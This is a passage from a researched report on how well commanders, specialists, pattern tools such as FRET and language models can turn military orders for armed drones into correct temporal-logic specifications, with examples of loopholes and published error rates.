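If experience is what counts, a week's course is the wrong way to prepare commanders. It would teach them the vocabulary, and perhaps make them more confident, but it wouldn't make them much better at finding loopholes. A career specialist could build up years of practice, but the expectation that this would help is inferred from findings on Z and from 13 people who called themselves familiar with formal methods.

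### How often officers misunderstand ordinary orders

Formulas would be an improvement if commanders misunderstood them less often than the prose and speech they already use to control force. The most useful measurement of how well prose and speech are understood comes from an experiment conducted in 2000 or earlier in four active-duty US Army battalions.

Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order. The order included a statement of intent, a short passage explaining an operation's purpose so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan fails. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. The investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their task but could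 still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders described what they expected their subordinates to do before the company commanders gave their decisions.

Battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 decisions (53%) as matching their intent. The investigator counted only 11 (34%), excluding six of the 17. Three of the six matched only by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation. The other three differed substantially from what the battalion commander had described, but he accepted them because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines".

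Comparing this result with the 45% from the capture-the-flag experiment does not show that people understand formulas better than orders. The investigator chose moments when the plan had broken down, which is when an order gives least guidance, and only 16 company commanders took part. Most decisions in most operations are easier. Still, the participants were professionals working in their own language with people they knew, and some had served under the same commander for up to 21 months. The data did not suggest that longer service together helped.

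Some of the causes resemble the problems with formulas. Some battalion and company commanders disagreed about the meaning of doctrinal terms such as "delay". Other officers stuck to their assigned task after events had made it obsolete, much as a planner would. The unsuccessful officers generally did not refer to the statement of intent.

The evidence on rules of engagement involves more serious consequences but includes no error rate. A Harvard Law School clinic's report on the US standing rules, discussed on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, criticises the definition of "hostile intent" as too vague. It concludes that this vagueness and poor application in the field led soldiers to kill and injure civilians whose behaviour was innocent. Writing the rule as a formula would not have fixed the problem, because somebody would still have had to decide what counts as hostile intent.

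Training on these rules can also be poor. In the Washington Examiner's *Rules of engagement; or, ROE vs. Wait* (2026), a veteran of the Army National Guard recalls that the army drilled his unit in how to fire but hardly at all in when to fire, and handed out a folded pamphlet without a briefing. This is only one man's recollection, but Martins (1994) made a related complaint in the *Military Law Review*, arguing that the US forces relied too heavily on a "legislative" model, in which someone writes rules and expects soldiers to apply them. A temporal-logic specification is the extreme case of that model. A planner, unlike a frightened soldier, will apply the text exactly, so the burden of getting it right shifts to whoever drafted it.

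### Repeating orders back, and repairing them

Armed forces' standard defence against misunderstanding is to have the subordinate explain the order back. A former commander expresses this idea in the title of a *Chief Executive* article on statements of intent, "I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me What You've Heard".

The battalion experiment shows the limits of briefing plans back. All 16 company commanders had done this before the situation reports arrived, yet most of their decisions did not match. A briefing confirms that the subordinate can describe the plan, but it may not cover the case in which the plan fails. Reading back a formula has the same weakness. If software reads back "no release until authorised", the commander will agree, but the statement does not cover what happens when authorisation lapses.

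The remedy proposed after the experiment was to present several awkward situations to a commander and his subordinates separately, film each of them reasoning aloud, and compare the recordings. This requires only an order, a camera and someone to run the session. A staff could also use this method on a planner, by asking the commander what should happen in each situation and comparing his answers with what the planner does.

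A human subordinate has other ways to make up for a flawed order. Suppose a lieutenant is ordered to "hold fire until authorised", receives clearance at 10:00 and hears at 10:05 that headquarters has withdrawn it. Almost any lieutenant would hold fire at 10:20. A planner working from (not r) W a, where r is a release and a is authorisation, could still release fire at 10:20, because the formula places no limit on releases after the first clearance.

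Subordinates can also ask a commander what he means, whereas an automated planner does not flag a formula that permits too much. During one exercise, a brigade commander wrote a long statement of intent that was mostly instructions about method. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify, he gave a short, irritated answer that was arguably clearer than the document: another task force would not get through unless the battalion did its job.

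People can also refuse unlawful orders. OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025) reports on a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey of 818 active-duty troops, most of whom could distinguish lawful from unlawful orders and said they would resist clearly illegal ones. Survey answers are a weak guide to what people do under fire, but a planner will follow an unlawful order unless somebody has already written the prohibition into its specification.

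These repairs are unreliable, as the 34% shows. A subordinate who "repairs" a restriction that his commander meant literally may kill people. The planner is more consistent, which helps if the specification is right. But if it is wrong, every drone that receives it makes the same mistake, whereas 16 company commanders would have made different ones.

### A specialist on the staff

Commanders might not write the formulas themselves, just as they don't draft most of their own paperwork. A trained specialist could work with the operations staff, as a legal adviser does, and turn the commander's order into a specification. The specialist could have years of practice, which short courses don't provide, and tools that most of the experts in the LTL studies didn't use.

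Relying on a specialist adds a step at which meaning can get lost. The specialist has to interpret the commander's intent as a subordinate would, faces all the difficulties seen in the battalion experiment, and may know less about tactics than a company commander. If the commander says "once cleared, you may engage", the specialist has to decide whether clearance lasts until the end of the mission, until someone withdraws it, or for one attack. Each reading requires a different formula, and a specialist who picks one without asking is making a command decision.

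The commander would not need to read the formula line by line, but would still have to check things that the specialist can't, such as what each proposition means in the world and which outcomes are unacceptable. For the proposition "authorised", the commander would check whether it is a state or a message, and which sensor or person makes it true. The commander could also name an unacceptable outcome, such as a release without authority, and the specialist could use a model checker to test whether the specification allows it.

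That exchange can fail if the specialist has the misconception that the check is supposed to catch. Suppose the specialist forgets the "always" and writes "r implies a", which restricts only the first step. The commander asks whether an unauthorised release is possible. The specialist formalises the question with the same omission, as "r and not a", which also covers only the first step. The checker correctly shows that the specification excludes this, and the commander hears that the drone can never fire without authority.

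Having two specialists write the formula separately would give better protection. Software can check whether their formulas are equivalent and, if they aren't, produce a trace that satisfies only one of them for the commander to judge. This check misses any mistake that both specialists make. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which software writes the formula instead. The user labels traces as acceptable or not and, when able, answers questions in ordinary language, and the software uses these responses to work out an LTLf formula. In the paper's example, every pickup must be followed by a delivery before the next pickup. A commander could use the same structure to require a damage report after each strike before the next one.

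### A study that would settle the question

Experts on human-AI teams already want more realistic experiments. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, a 2023 survey of researchers, one respondent wanted the tasks and systems to be as close as possible to those of real warfighters. Others would accept anyone from undergraduates to serving personnel as participants. One proposed varying team skill and task complexity separately, with three levels of each. A useful study of mission specifications would need serving officers, and should give students some of the same questions to make the existing results easier to interpret.

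The main comparison should test prose orders and formulas in the same way. Each commander would receive a mission and first record what the force should do in, say, ten situations, including a lapse of authority and a lost link. The mission would then go out in three forms: an ordinary order to human subordinates, a formula written by a trained officer, and a formula written by a specialist and approved by the commander. Officers who did not know which form had been used would compare the force's behaviour with the commander's recorded answers, counting separately the cases where it used violence the commander had ruled out and the cases where it failed to act.

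A second part would test approval by having officers review specifications under a realistic time limit, some alone and some with a staff. Half the specifications would contain a planted loophole in one version of the test, but only one in twenty would in another, because reviewers who rarely see a fault may stop looking. The researchers would report how many bad specifications the officers caught and how many good ones they rejected. Officers would have to name each loophole so that lucky guesses didn't count.

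A study of the effect of training would assign officers at random to no course, a short course in notation, or the same number of hours spent hunting for loopholes, and test everyone again six months later. It would need larger samples than the STL drawing experiment. Each group would need about 93 independent judgements to give the study an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70% of loopholes caught. Several answers from one officer aren't fully independent, so a study with a dozen officers per group could easily miss an effect of that size.

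Using formulas to command armed drones would be justified if the drones followed the commanders' recorded intent at least as often as human subordinates did, without making more unauthorised attacks. A higher average match would not be enough if the drones kept reliably to their routes but more of them fired after their authority to attack had lapsed.

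## Whether structured English, patterns and diagrams reduce errors

Many toolmakers have built software that writes the formula, so the user only has to choose a ready-made pattern, fill in a sentence of restricted English or draw a diagram. In an experiment with over 200 students, those who used patterns captured about half of what a set of rules meant, while those who used LTL captured less than a third.

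The tools therefore help, but they leave many errors. They handle brackets and nesting for the user, but do much less to prevent confusion over words like "until", "when" and "before", which have an everyday meaning, a technical meaning, and sometimes a different technical meaning in another tool.

### Patterns

Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published the best-known catalogue in the late 1990s. An author makes two choices from it. The pattern states what has to happen, and the scope states during which part of the mission. The main options, in the wording that Czepa and colleagues use, are:

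| Choice | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Pattern | x never occurs; x always occurs; x occurs; x occurs at most n times; x precedes y; x leads to y |
| Scope | the whole mission; before s; after s; between s and t; after s until t |

Each combination has an LTL template with gaps for the propositions. For "x leads to y" over the whole mission, the template is G(x implies F y). Sogokon and colleagues quote a military scenario in which, if a rescued unit reaches a friendly base, a particular drone must meet it there with medical supplies. If u means that the unit is at the base and d that the drone is there with supplies, the specification's author writes "u leads to d" and gets G(u implies F d). The template supplies the G ("always"), so the author can't omit it, as Greenman and colleagues' students often did when they wrote formulas by hand. But the template sets no deadline, so a delivery a week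 later would still satisfy the formula.

Templates save more work on longer rules. In an example from Dwyer and his co-authors, a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the doors opening there. The LTL formula for this rule has five nested "untils". Someone using the catalogue instead combines "occurs at most 2 times" with the "between" scope.

Let r mean that a weapon is released, and let a mean that authorisation is in force. The template "a precedes r" then gives (not r) W a. It uses weak until, so it avoids the mistake Czepa and colleagues made when they wrote an "unless" rule by hand with strong until. Like any weak until, it still allows a weapon to be released after authorisation has lapsed.

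An author who thinks of the lapse can make the specification correct by adding another rule. Let g be true only at the step when headquarters grants authorisation, and w only at the step when headquarters withdraws it. "g precedes r" covers the time before the first grant. "After w until g, r never occurs" covers every later gap, and its template is G((w and not g) implies ((not r) W g)).

But the author has to pick exactly that scope. "Between w and g, r never occurs" sounds much the same, but it applies only if g eventually follows w. If headquarters withdraws authorisation at step 5 and never restores it, the rule does not forbid a release at step 9. The "before" scope has a similar exception, which an officer could not tell from the word itself. "Before a, r never occurs" becomes F a implies ((not r) U a), so a drone that never receives authorisation may fire at any time.

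### Patterns for robots

In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements for mobile robots from robotics papers and organised the recurring problems into 22 patterns for movement, avoidance and reactions to events. Their tool, PsAlM, lets users combine patterns with "and" and "or" in structured English, and translates the result into LTL or a related logic.

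The movement patterns deal well with the early visits to waypoint 2 that Humphrey and colleagues had warned about. In the catalogue, F(w1 and F w2) is a "sequenced visit", which allows an early visit. An "ordered visit" adds (not w2) U w1, which forbids it, and a "strict ordered visit" also forbids returning to waypoint 1 before reaching waypoint 2. A plain "visit" allows any order. Having to choose among these four at least helps an author notice that the English was ambiguous.

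The avoidance patterns are less reliable guides. Suppose an officer wants a drone to stay out of a zone until authorised, with z for "the drone is in the zone" and a for "the drone is authorised to enter". The nearest entry is "past avoidance", whose template is (not z) U a. This is strong until, so the mission fails if authorisation never comes, even if the drone stays out. Menghi and colleagues illustrate the pattern with the requirement that if the robot enters one location, it should not have visited another before. A robot that never enters the first location satisfies this requirement but violates the template.

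The template for "at most three visits" can also surprise readers, because it counts the steps a drone spends at a location. A drone that arrives once and hovers there for four steps exceeds the limit.

### FRET, field by field

NASA's Ames Research Center and other teams developed FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which lets authors type their own sentences in a restricted English called FRETISH. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which concerns a robot that helps people dress, lists earlier uses in aerospace, robotics and medical devices. A FRETISH sentence has these main fields, in this order:

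- **Scope** gives the mode or period in which the rule applies, such as "in attack mode". Without it, the rule covers the whole mission.
- **Condition** gives the circumstances that trigger the rule.
- **Component** names the part of the system that has to obey, followed by the word "shall".
- **Timing** gives one of ten options for when the response must hold, such as "immediately", "always" or "within 10 seconds".
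- **Response** is "satisfy" followed by a statement that is true or false at each step.

Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, added an optional field for probabilities and a new kind of condition, which raised the number of templates from 160 to 560. People who write requirements seem to use the scope field rarely. It is empty in 38 of the 42 requirements in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), and in 320 of the 334 that Mavridou and colleagues expressed. Most of the meaning therefore depends on the condition and the timing.

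The table gives seven FRETISH sentences that an English speaker might accept as versions of the rule "no release without authorisation in force". The formulas follow from Mavridou and colleagues' published definitions, but omit the probability notation. In FRETISH, "!" means "not" and "=>" means "implies". The last three columns show whether each sentence allows a release at step 2 when authorisation is never in force, at step 3 when it was in force only at step 1, and at step 2 when it is in force only at step 2.

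| FRETISH sentence | Formula | Never authorised | Lapsed | Authorised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone shall always satisfy (release => authorised) | G(r implies a) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Whenever !authorised Drone shall immediately satisfy !release | G(not a implies not r) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| When !authorised Drone shall immediately satisfy !release | (not a implies not r) and G((a and X not a) implies X not r) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
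| When !authorised Drone shall always satisfy !release | (not a implies G not r) and G((a and X not a) implies X G not r) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Whenever !authorised Drone shall satisfy !release | G(not a implies F not r) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drone shall until authorised satisfy !release | (not r) W a | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drone shall before release satisfy authorised | (not r) W (a and not r) | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

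Only the first two are correct, and they are equivalent. The third differs from the second by one word. In FRET, "whenever" applies at every step where the condition is true, but "when", "if" and "upon" apply only at the step where it becomes true, or at the first step if it is already true then. The third sentence therefore forbids a release at the first step if there is no authorisation then, and at any step where authorisation lapses, but it lets the drone fire one step later, still without authorisation. Many English speakers use "when" and "whenever" interchangeably in standing orders.

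The fourth sentence is instead too strict. Its "always" applies from the trigger to the end of the mission, so a drone that starts without authorisation can never fire, even after it is authorised.

The fifth sentence omits the timing, which FRET allows. The default is "eventually", so the rule requires only that, after any unauthorised step, there be some moment when the drone isn't releasing a weapon. A drone that drops one bomb and then stops satisfies it. FRET's grammar prevents malformed formulas, but leaving out "always", the most common error in the student studies, produces a weaker rule in FRET than in LTL. Leaving it out of the first sentence gives "r implies a" in LTL, which at least restricts the first step. In FRET it gives F(r implies a), which is true if the drone holds fire at any one step.

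FRET's "until" is weak, meaning that the awaited event need not occur. People who already read "until" this way would understand it correctly in FRET but misread the strong until in LTL and in the robotic catalogue, which requires the event. An officer who moved between tools with different definitions would carry over the wrong one.

"After" also has an unexpected meaning. With the timing "after 10 minutes", the response must not hold during the ten minutes and must hold at the next time unit. If an officer types "when authorised Drone shall after 10 minutes satisfy release" to mean that the drone may fire at any time once ten minutes have passed, the officer has instead ordered it to fire as soon as they have passed.

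Even FRET's developers have confused two such meanings. A rule with the scope "in attack mode" has to apply even if the mode never ends. Mavridou and colleagues first used a setting that applied the rule only if the mode eventually ended, the same gap as in Dwyer's "before" scope. They found the mistake by automatically testing their formulas on randomly generated models, and they note that a reader could easily miss it because the formulas look so similar.

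### What FRET shows the author

FRET gives authors some help noticing such differences by explaining each sentence in structured text and a diagram. *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?* (2022) describes the diagram, which marks the scope, triggering condition, stopping condition and the interval in which the rule must hold. A diagram of the third sentence in the table would show the response at a single point after the trigger, and a careful author might ask about the steps that follow.

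A simulator also lets the author set each proposition to true or false step by step and see whether the requirement holds. Anyone who tries a release at step 2 without authorisation will immediately find the fault in the third sentence. But the author has to think of that trace, and participants in the STL experiments often failed to think of the bad case.

LTLMoP, a software package for building and testing robot controllers, uses restricted English in a similar way. The user writes sentences about named regions on a map and what the robot senses. The software translates these sentences into LTL and synthesises a controller.

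### Drawing a mission

Graphical editors replace the sentence with a diagram. LTLvis, which researchers at Arizona State University presented in 2013, lets a user lay out a robot mission as nodes joined by arrows, and converts the graph into LTL. The graph shows the overall order of a mission at a glance, but an arrow from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2 could mean either the sequenced visit or the ordered visit. The editor's designers have to pick one meaning, and the user can't tell from the arrow which one they picked.

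*ViSpec* (2015) presents a tool that handles time limits. Users build a tree diagram, which the software translates into a formula in metric temporal logic. Like STL, this logic adds time windows to LTL. Suppose a commander wants a drone's weapon to be safe within 5 seconds of losing the link, and to stay safe for 60 seconds. Let l mean that the link is down and s that the weapon is safe. In a tree editor, the "within 5 seconds" block goes above the "for 60 seconds" block, which gives G(l implies F[0,5] G[0,60] s).

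If the author swaps the two timed blocks, the formula becomes G(l implies G[0,60] F[0,5] s). This requires only that, throughout the minute, the next safe moment is never more than 5 seconds away. A weapon armed for four seconds out of every five satisfies it. Both diagrams contain the same blocks, and an editor that checks only whether the blocks fit together would accept either.

### Results from tests on people

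Czepa and colleagues' test with rules about lending, surgery and building work is also the main experiment comparing notations for writing specifications. They randomly assigned 215 students to use LTL, Dwyer's patterns or EPL, a language for monitoring streams of events. The scores measure how much of each rule's meaning the students' answers captured.

| Group | LTL | Patterns | EPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
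| Bachelor's students | 28% | 50% | 38% |
| Master's students | 31% | 47% | 50% |
| At least a year in industry (from both courses) | 31% | 49% | 44% |

Patterns clearly beat LTL in every row. A randomly chosen bachelor's student from the pattern group would outscore one from the LTL group about 84% of the time, compared with 78% for master's students. The averages exclude a few people, including three of the 20 master's students assigned to patterns. One came unprepared, and the other two answered with Boolean formulas or flow diagrams instead of patterns. Excluding them may make patterns look slightly better, but it can't explain a gap this large.

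Bachelor's students averaged 69% for syntactic correctness with patterns and 57% with LTL, a gain of 12 points. The gain in correct meaning was larger, at 22 points. One possible explanation is that the templates supply operators that people forget, but the published scores are not broken down by misconception, so they don't show which errors disappeared.

Master's students did as well with EPL as with patterns, which complicates the case for controlled English. An EPL author gives the rule an initial verdict, then lists the event sequences that change that verdict. Perhaps both groups benefited from not having to fit everything into one nested formula.

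Pattern users' answers still missed half the meaning, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Among people with at least a year in industry, pattern users scored 18 points higher than LTL users, but they agreed that their answer was correct in 34% of replies, compared with 38% for LTL users. Patterns did not save time either. Bachelor's students took an average of 49 minutes with patterns and 43 with LTL, but the difference was not significant. They found patterns only slightly easier, agreeing that they were easy to apply in 25% of replies, compared with 17% for LTL.

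Patterns also helped with reading in Czepa and Zdun's two earlier experiments. Participants saw a specification and a trace and judged whether a given verdict was correct. The groups also differed in speed in most comparisons. Participants never had to find a loophole without being given a trace. Siu and colleagues, however, did not find that putting STL formulas into indented English helped with reading.

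The evidence on graphical tools is weaker. In the *ViSpec* study, people with no experience of working with requirements and people from industry who had such experience both produced formal specifications with the tool, but a number of the specifications were wrong. In *A Domain-Specific Language for Verifying Software Requirement Constraints* (2019), four people used a graphical language that expresses constraints on software but has no temporal operators. They rated it from 8 to 10 out of 10 and mostly worked with little help, but struggled with implication. Rules such as "no release without authorisation" are implications, so changing the notation may not be enough to prevent errors in them.

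### Whether two people would choose the same pattern

Menghi and colleagues tested their catalogue on 436 requirements written in natural language for existing robot applications. Two of the researchers independently chose patterns for each requirement.

| Outcome | Requirements |
| --- | --- |
| At least one judged that the catalogue could not express it | 66 |
| At least one judged it ambiguous | 102 |
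| Both chose the same patterns | 112 |
| They chose different patterns, though neither had called it ambiguous | 156 |

When two designers of the pattern catalogue both thought a requirement was clear and expressible, they chose the same patterns in only 112 of 268 cases (42%). Some of their differing choices may have been logically equivalent, so this figure probably understates their real agreement. Menghi and colleagues take the result as evidence that patterns reduce ambiguity, since each choice has one exact meaning. Patterns do make the formula unambiguous, but a commander still has to choose the right pattern, and the designers often chose differently when neither saw any ambiguity in the requirement.

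The evaluation of coverage also favours the catalogue. Menghi and colleagues report that their patterns could produce 1,154 of 1,251 existing specifications (92%). In the largest set, though, only 424 of 1,216 matched at first. Many of the rest matched after the researchers added variants of existing patterns to the catalogue, so the 92% isn't a prediction of coverage for a new set of missions.

### How far controlled English is intuitive

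*An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language* (Henkel, Hauff and colleagues) examines how closely people's intuitive understanding of Konrad and Cheng's restricted-English pattern language matches its formal semantics. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a controlled experiment on how people read FRETISH, so the evidence about FRET comes from the experience of its developers and their partners.

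Reported experience with FRET and its language, FRETISH, is fairly positive. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) describes FRETISH as a useful intermediate language that logicians and engineers could share without a steep learning curve. Mavridou and colleagues used FRET for 21 requirements from an aviation company on how an aircraft perceives its surroundings while taxiing, taking off and landing. The company's representative said that FRET made formalisation accessible to typical engineers and took only a short time to learn.

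But the representative also said that conditions and modes need a deeper understanding "that goes beyond the immediate natural intuition of a novice user". The representative was an expert in formal logic, yet confirming that the 21 formalisations matched their intended meaning took about 30 hours of discussion over several months, which is more time than a commander has when preparing a mission for the next day.

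One published requirement says that a detector must detect an obstruction on the runway before the aircraft reaches an unsafe distance from it. FRET's "before" doesn't require the detection to happen, so the formula is also true if the aircraft never gets that close and the detector never detects anything. An engineer might want that, or might have assumed that "before" requires detection, and discussion has to settle which. In the same requirement, the minimum probability is "0.99%" in the English and 0.9999 in the FRETISH. Both are legal numbers, so the grammar doesn't reject either.

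### What no template can hold

Authors fairly often find no suitable template and have to write the formula by hand or settle for the nearest match. Besides the 66 requirements that Menghi and colleagues' catalogue could not express, FRET could not express 57 of the 391 that Mavridou and colleagues collected, some of them from defence and transport.

One common gap is time windows that start after a delay. FRET can require an event within 12 minutes, but not between 10 and 12 minutes from now. Suppose a drone must transmit its position at least once between 10 and 12 minutes from now, and may also transmit earlier. An author might write two sentences, one forbidding transmission for the first 10 minutes and another requiring it within 12. Each sentence is legal FRETISH, but together they forbid earlier transmissions that should be allowed.

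Other orders can't be written in LTL at all. As Sogokon and colleagues point out, LTL can't express that it is always possible for a robot to reach some location, because a trace records what happens and not what could have happened. "It must always be possible to recall the drone" has the same form. A related logic called CTL can express it, but FRET translates its non-probabilistic sentences into LTL. An author might instead write that the drone eventually returns, which would allow a long period when nobody could recall it.

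Templates also cannot express comparisons between courses of events. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to take the shortest route. No one can tell from a single trace whether it did so without knowing the alternatives. An order to choose the attack that does the least harm to civilians requires the same kind of comparison. A template can cap the estimated harm at a fixed number, but a plan that stays under the cap satisfies the template even if another plan would have harmed no civilians.

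## Whether language models can translate orders into correct formulas

A commander can give an order in ordinary English and have a language model translate it into a formula. On short instructions with one sensible reading, 2026 models write the correct formula more than nine times in ten, but they do worse as formulas get more complicated. If an order is ambiguous, a model can also accurately translate a meaning the commander didn't intend.

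### From an order to a formula

To translate the order "never release a weapon while the link is down", the translator first has to find the propositions in it. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Lang2LTL, an early system for robots moving among landmarks, did this. One module picks out the phrases that name things, and another matches each phrase to a proposition. A third replaces the propositions with placeholders, so the language model that writes the formula has to handle only the temporal structure. For this order, the model would receive "never A while B" and write G(not(A and B)), and the software would then put the propositions back.

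In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) separately tested whether models can find the propositions in a sentence, using 144 sentences. "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute" contains two propositions, each negated, but several models treated the whole sentence as one. A model that did this to "do not enter the zone and do not release a weapon" would produce a formula with a single proposition that no sensor on the drone reports. Detailed instructions helped a lot. On a measure that penalises both missed and spurious propositions, the weakest model scored 25% with a brief prompt, while every model scored above 77% with a detailed one.

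Systems differ most in how they produce the formula. *nl2spec* (2023) has the model pair pieces of the sentence with pieces of formula, and the user can correct these pairs before the model writes the whole formula. Sundarsingh and colleagues build the formula one symbol at a time. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classifier instead of generating text. The classifier picks answers to fixed questions, such as whether the order names a place to avoid and which place it is. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, so a drone could carry it, but it can only output formulas within the range its designers gave it.

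In *LTLGuard*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) help small models write valid LTL formulas by blocking any word fragment that would break LTL's grammar, showing the model similar solved examples, and sending the parser's error messages back to it. On 70 requirements, the full system raised the share of Mistral-7B's formulas that were valid from 10% to 93%, but only 39% were correct. When the researchers put the grammar in the prompt of a stronger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and blocked invalid fragments, 97% of its formulas were valid, but the share of correct ones fell from 69% to 50%. That share recovered, to 76%, only when the software added the solved examples.

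LTLGuard then checks whether the formulas contradict one another. Given "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made", it correctly reports a conflict. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "no request shall be granted", the model mistranslated it as "no request is ever made". The checker still found a conflict, which in this case exposed the mistranslation. With "requests are never granted", one version of the system translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". This error hides the conflict, because formulas joined by "or" are contradictory only if each one is impossible by itself.

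A consistency check also misses the errors that matter most for weapons, those that weaken a rule. Let r mean "a weapon is released" and a mean "authorisation is in force". If the model drops the "always" from G(r implies a), the remaining rule restricts only the first step. Weakening a rule can't create a contradiction, so the checker won't flag the change. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 86% of its formulas were valid, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference. At least 58% therefore passed these automatic checks but differed in meaning from the reference.

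### How researchers score a translation

The reference is a formula that someone paired with the sentence in advance. The crudest score, text match, would mark "not F(r and not a)" wrong against G(r implies a), although both allow exactly the same traces. A logical equivalence test avoids this error by searching for a trace that one formula accepts and the other rejects.

Equivalence testing works only if both formulas use the same propositions, so many experiments give the model a list of them. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which concerns a logic for describing what groups of agents can bring about, has no shared vocabulary. It checks for an exact match and, if there is none, uses another language model to judge whether the meanings agree, so the score can depend on that model's judgment.

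For weapons it is more useful to know which way a wrong formula errs. If every trace the output allows is also one the reference allows, the output may be too strict, but it gives the drone no extra freedom to fire. Danso and colleagues checked both directions. In one test they gave Claude 4.5 a sample of 56 items from Greenman and colleagues' 2022 study, with no worked examples. The published percentages correspond to 54 usable formulas:

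| Compared with the reference | Formulas |
| --- | --- |
| Equivalent | 25 |
| More permissive | 14 |
| Stricter | 4 |
| Both, on different traces | 11 |

The sample is small, but the errors lean in the dangerous direction. (The paper describes a tendency towards "over-specification" in the older models it tested. By its own definitions, their formulas too were more often too permissive than too strict.)

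### What the scores show

In their main experiment, Danso and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 306 items from the 2022 study and 141 from textbooks. Averaged over all models and prompts, 24% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference, and only about half were valid. Asking for the formula as Python code raised the best result to 61% according to the paper's text, or 72% according to its summary table. These models are now old, and the averages include deliberately sparse prompts.

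Three other papers from 2026 used newer models. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues) generated formulas at random, turned them into English by fixed rules and had language models paraphrase the results. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues) gave GPT-5.2 twenty solved examples and tested it on a public benchmark. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues) audited four older benchmarks and removed the ambiguous items from two of them.

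| Models | Test | Equivalent to the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 (Danso and colleagues) | 56 items from the 2022 study | 46–54% |
| GPT-5.2 (Wang and colleagues) | Benchmark instructions, STL | 45–58% |
| GPT-5.5 (Bayat and colleagues) | Random formulas in English | 63–67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Bayat and colleagues) | Random formulas in English | 68–69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, averaged (Saha and colleagues) | Two benchmarks without ambiguous items | 93% and 97% |

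Stronger models have come out since, so all these figures probably understate what the best systems can do now. The range from 45% to 97% also reflects differences between the tests more than differences between the models. On Wang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.2 was wrong about half the time, while an older and much smaller model that other researchers had trained on such data was wrong only about 2% of the time. The small model has presumably learned the benchmark's conventions, such as which formula goes with a particular phrase, and is unlikely to understand temporal logic better than GPT-5.2.

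The audits support this explanation, because many of the models' apparent errors turned out to be faults in the English. Bayat and colleagues reviewed sentences that every model had got wrong and ended up rewriting 29% of all their paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by 9 to 11 points. When Saha and colleagues removed ambiguous items, the score for plain prompting rose from 86% to 93% on one benchmark and from 77% to 97% on the other. On a third benchmark, 76% of the test items also appeared in the training data, so a system could score well by remembering them.

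Even after those corrections, Bayat and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as formulas got longer and more deeply nested. Their largest formulas have up to 80 symbols, more than any commander would dictate. But each exception to a standing order adds a layer of nesting, and a mission order has many exceptions.

In Greenman and colleagues' study, researchers got 72% of their formulas right and students got 53%. Claude 4.5 did roughly as well as the students on material from the same study, but the comparison is uncertain because the two sets of questions weren't identical. Claude 4.5 is also no longer a leading model.

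### One order, two correct formulas

Suppose a commander says "do not fire when the link and the camera are not working". This could mean that the drone must hold fire unless both are working, or that it must hold fire only if both have failed. LTLGuard's researchers met the same ambiguity in a benchmark sentence about two conditions that "do not hold". With l for "the link works", c for "the camera works" and r for a release, the two formulas are:

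- G(not(l and c) implies not r), the strict reading.
- G((not l and not c) implies not r), the loose reading.

| At the moment of release | Strict reading | Loose reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both work | Allowed | Allowed |
| Link works, camera has failed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Camera works, link has failed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Both have failed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Both formulas are valid, satisfiable and faithful to the sentence. Under the loose reading, the drone may fire without seeing its target as long as headquarters can still contact it. A benchmark's author has to label one reading correct, and a model that picks the other is marked wrong. The label reflects what the author meant or assumed, which may not be what the commander meant.

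In LTLGuard, the choice between a strict and a loose reading can depend on which solved examples the software retrieves. Qwen2.5-14B gave the strict reading when the library contained a near-duplicate of the benchmark sentence, and the loose reading when it didn't. Changing the formula stored with that example changed the output in the same direction. An armed force could use stored examples to make every translation follow its own doctrine. But whoever maintains the library also decides what ambiguous orders mean, probably without a commander noticing.

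Benchmarks contain many choices of this kind. Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions that appear more than once with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator can match all of them. For the instruction "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places, the reference formula lets the robot visit AP2 before AP1. Saha and colleagues argue that the word "first" should rule that out. Humphrey and colleagues warned drone operators about the same gap.

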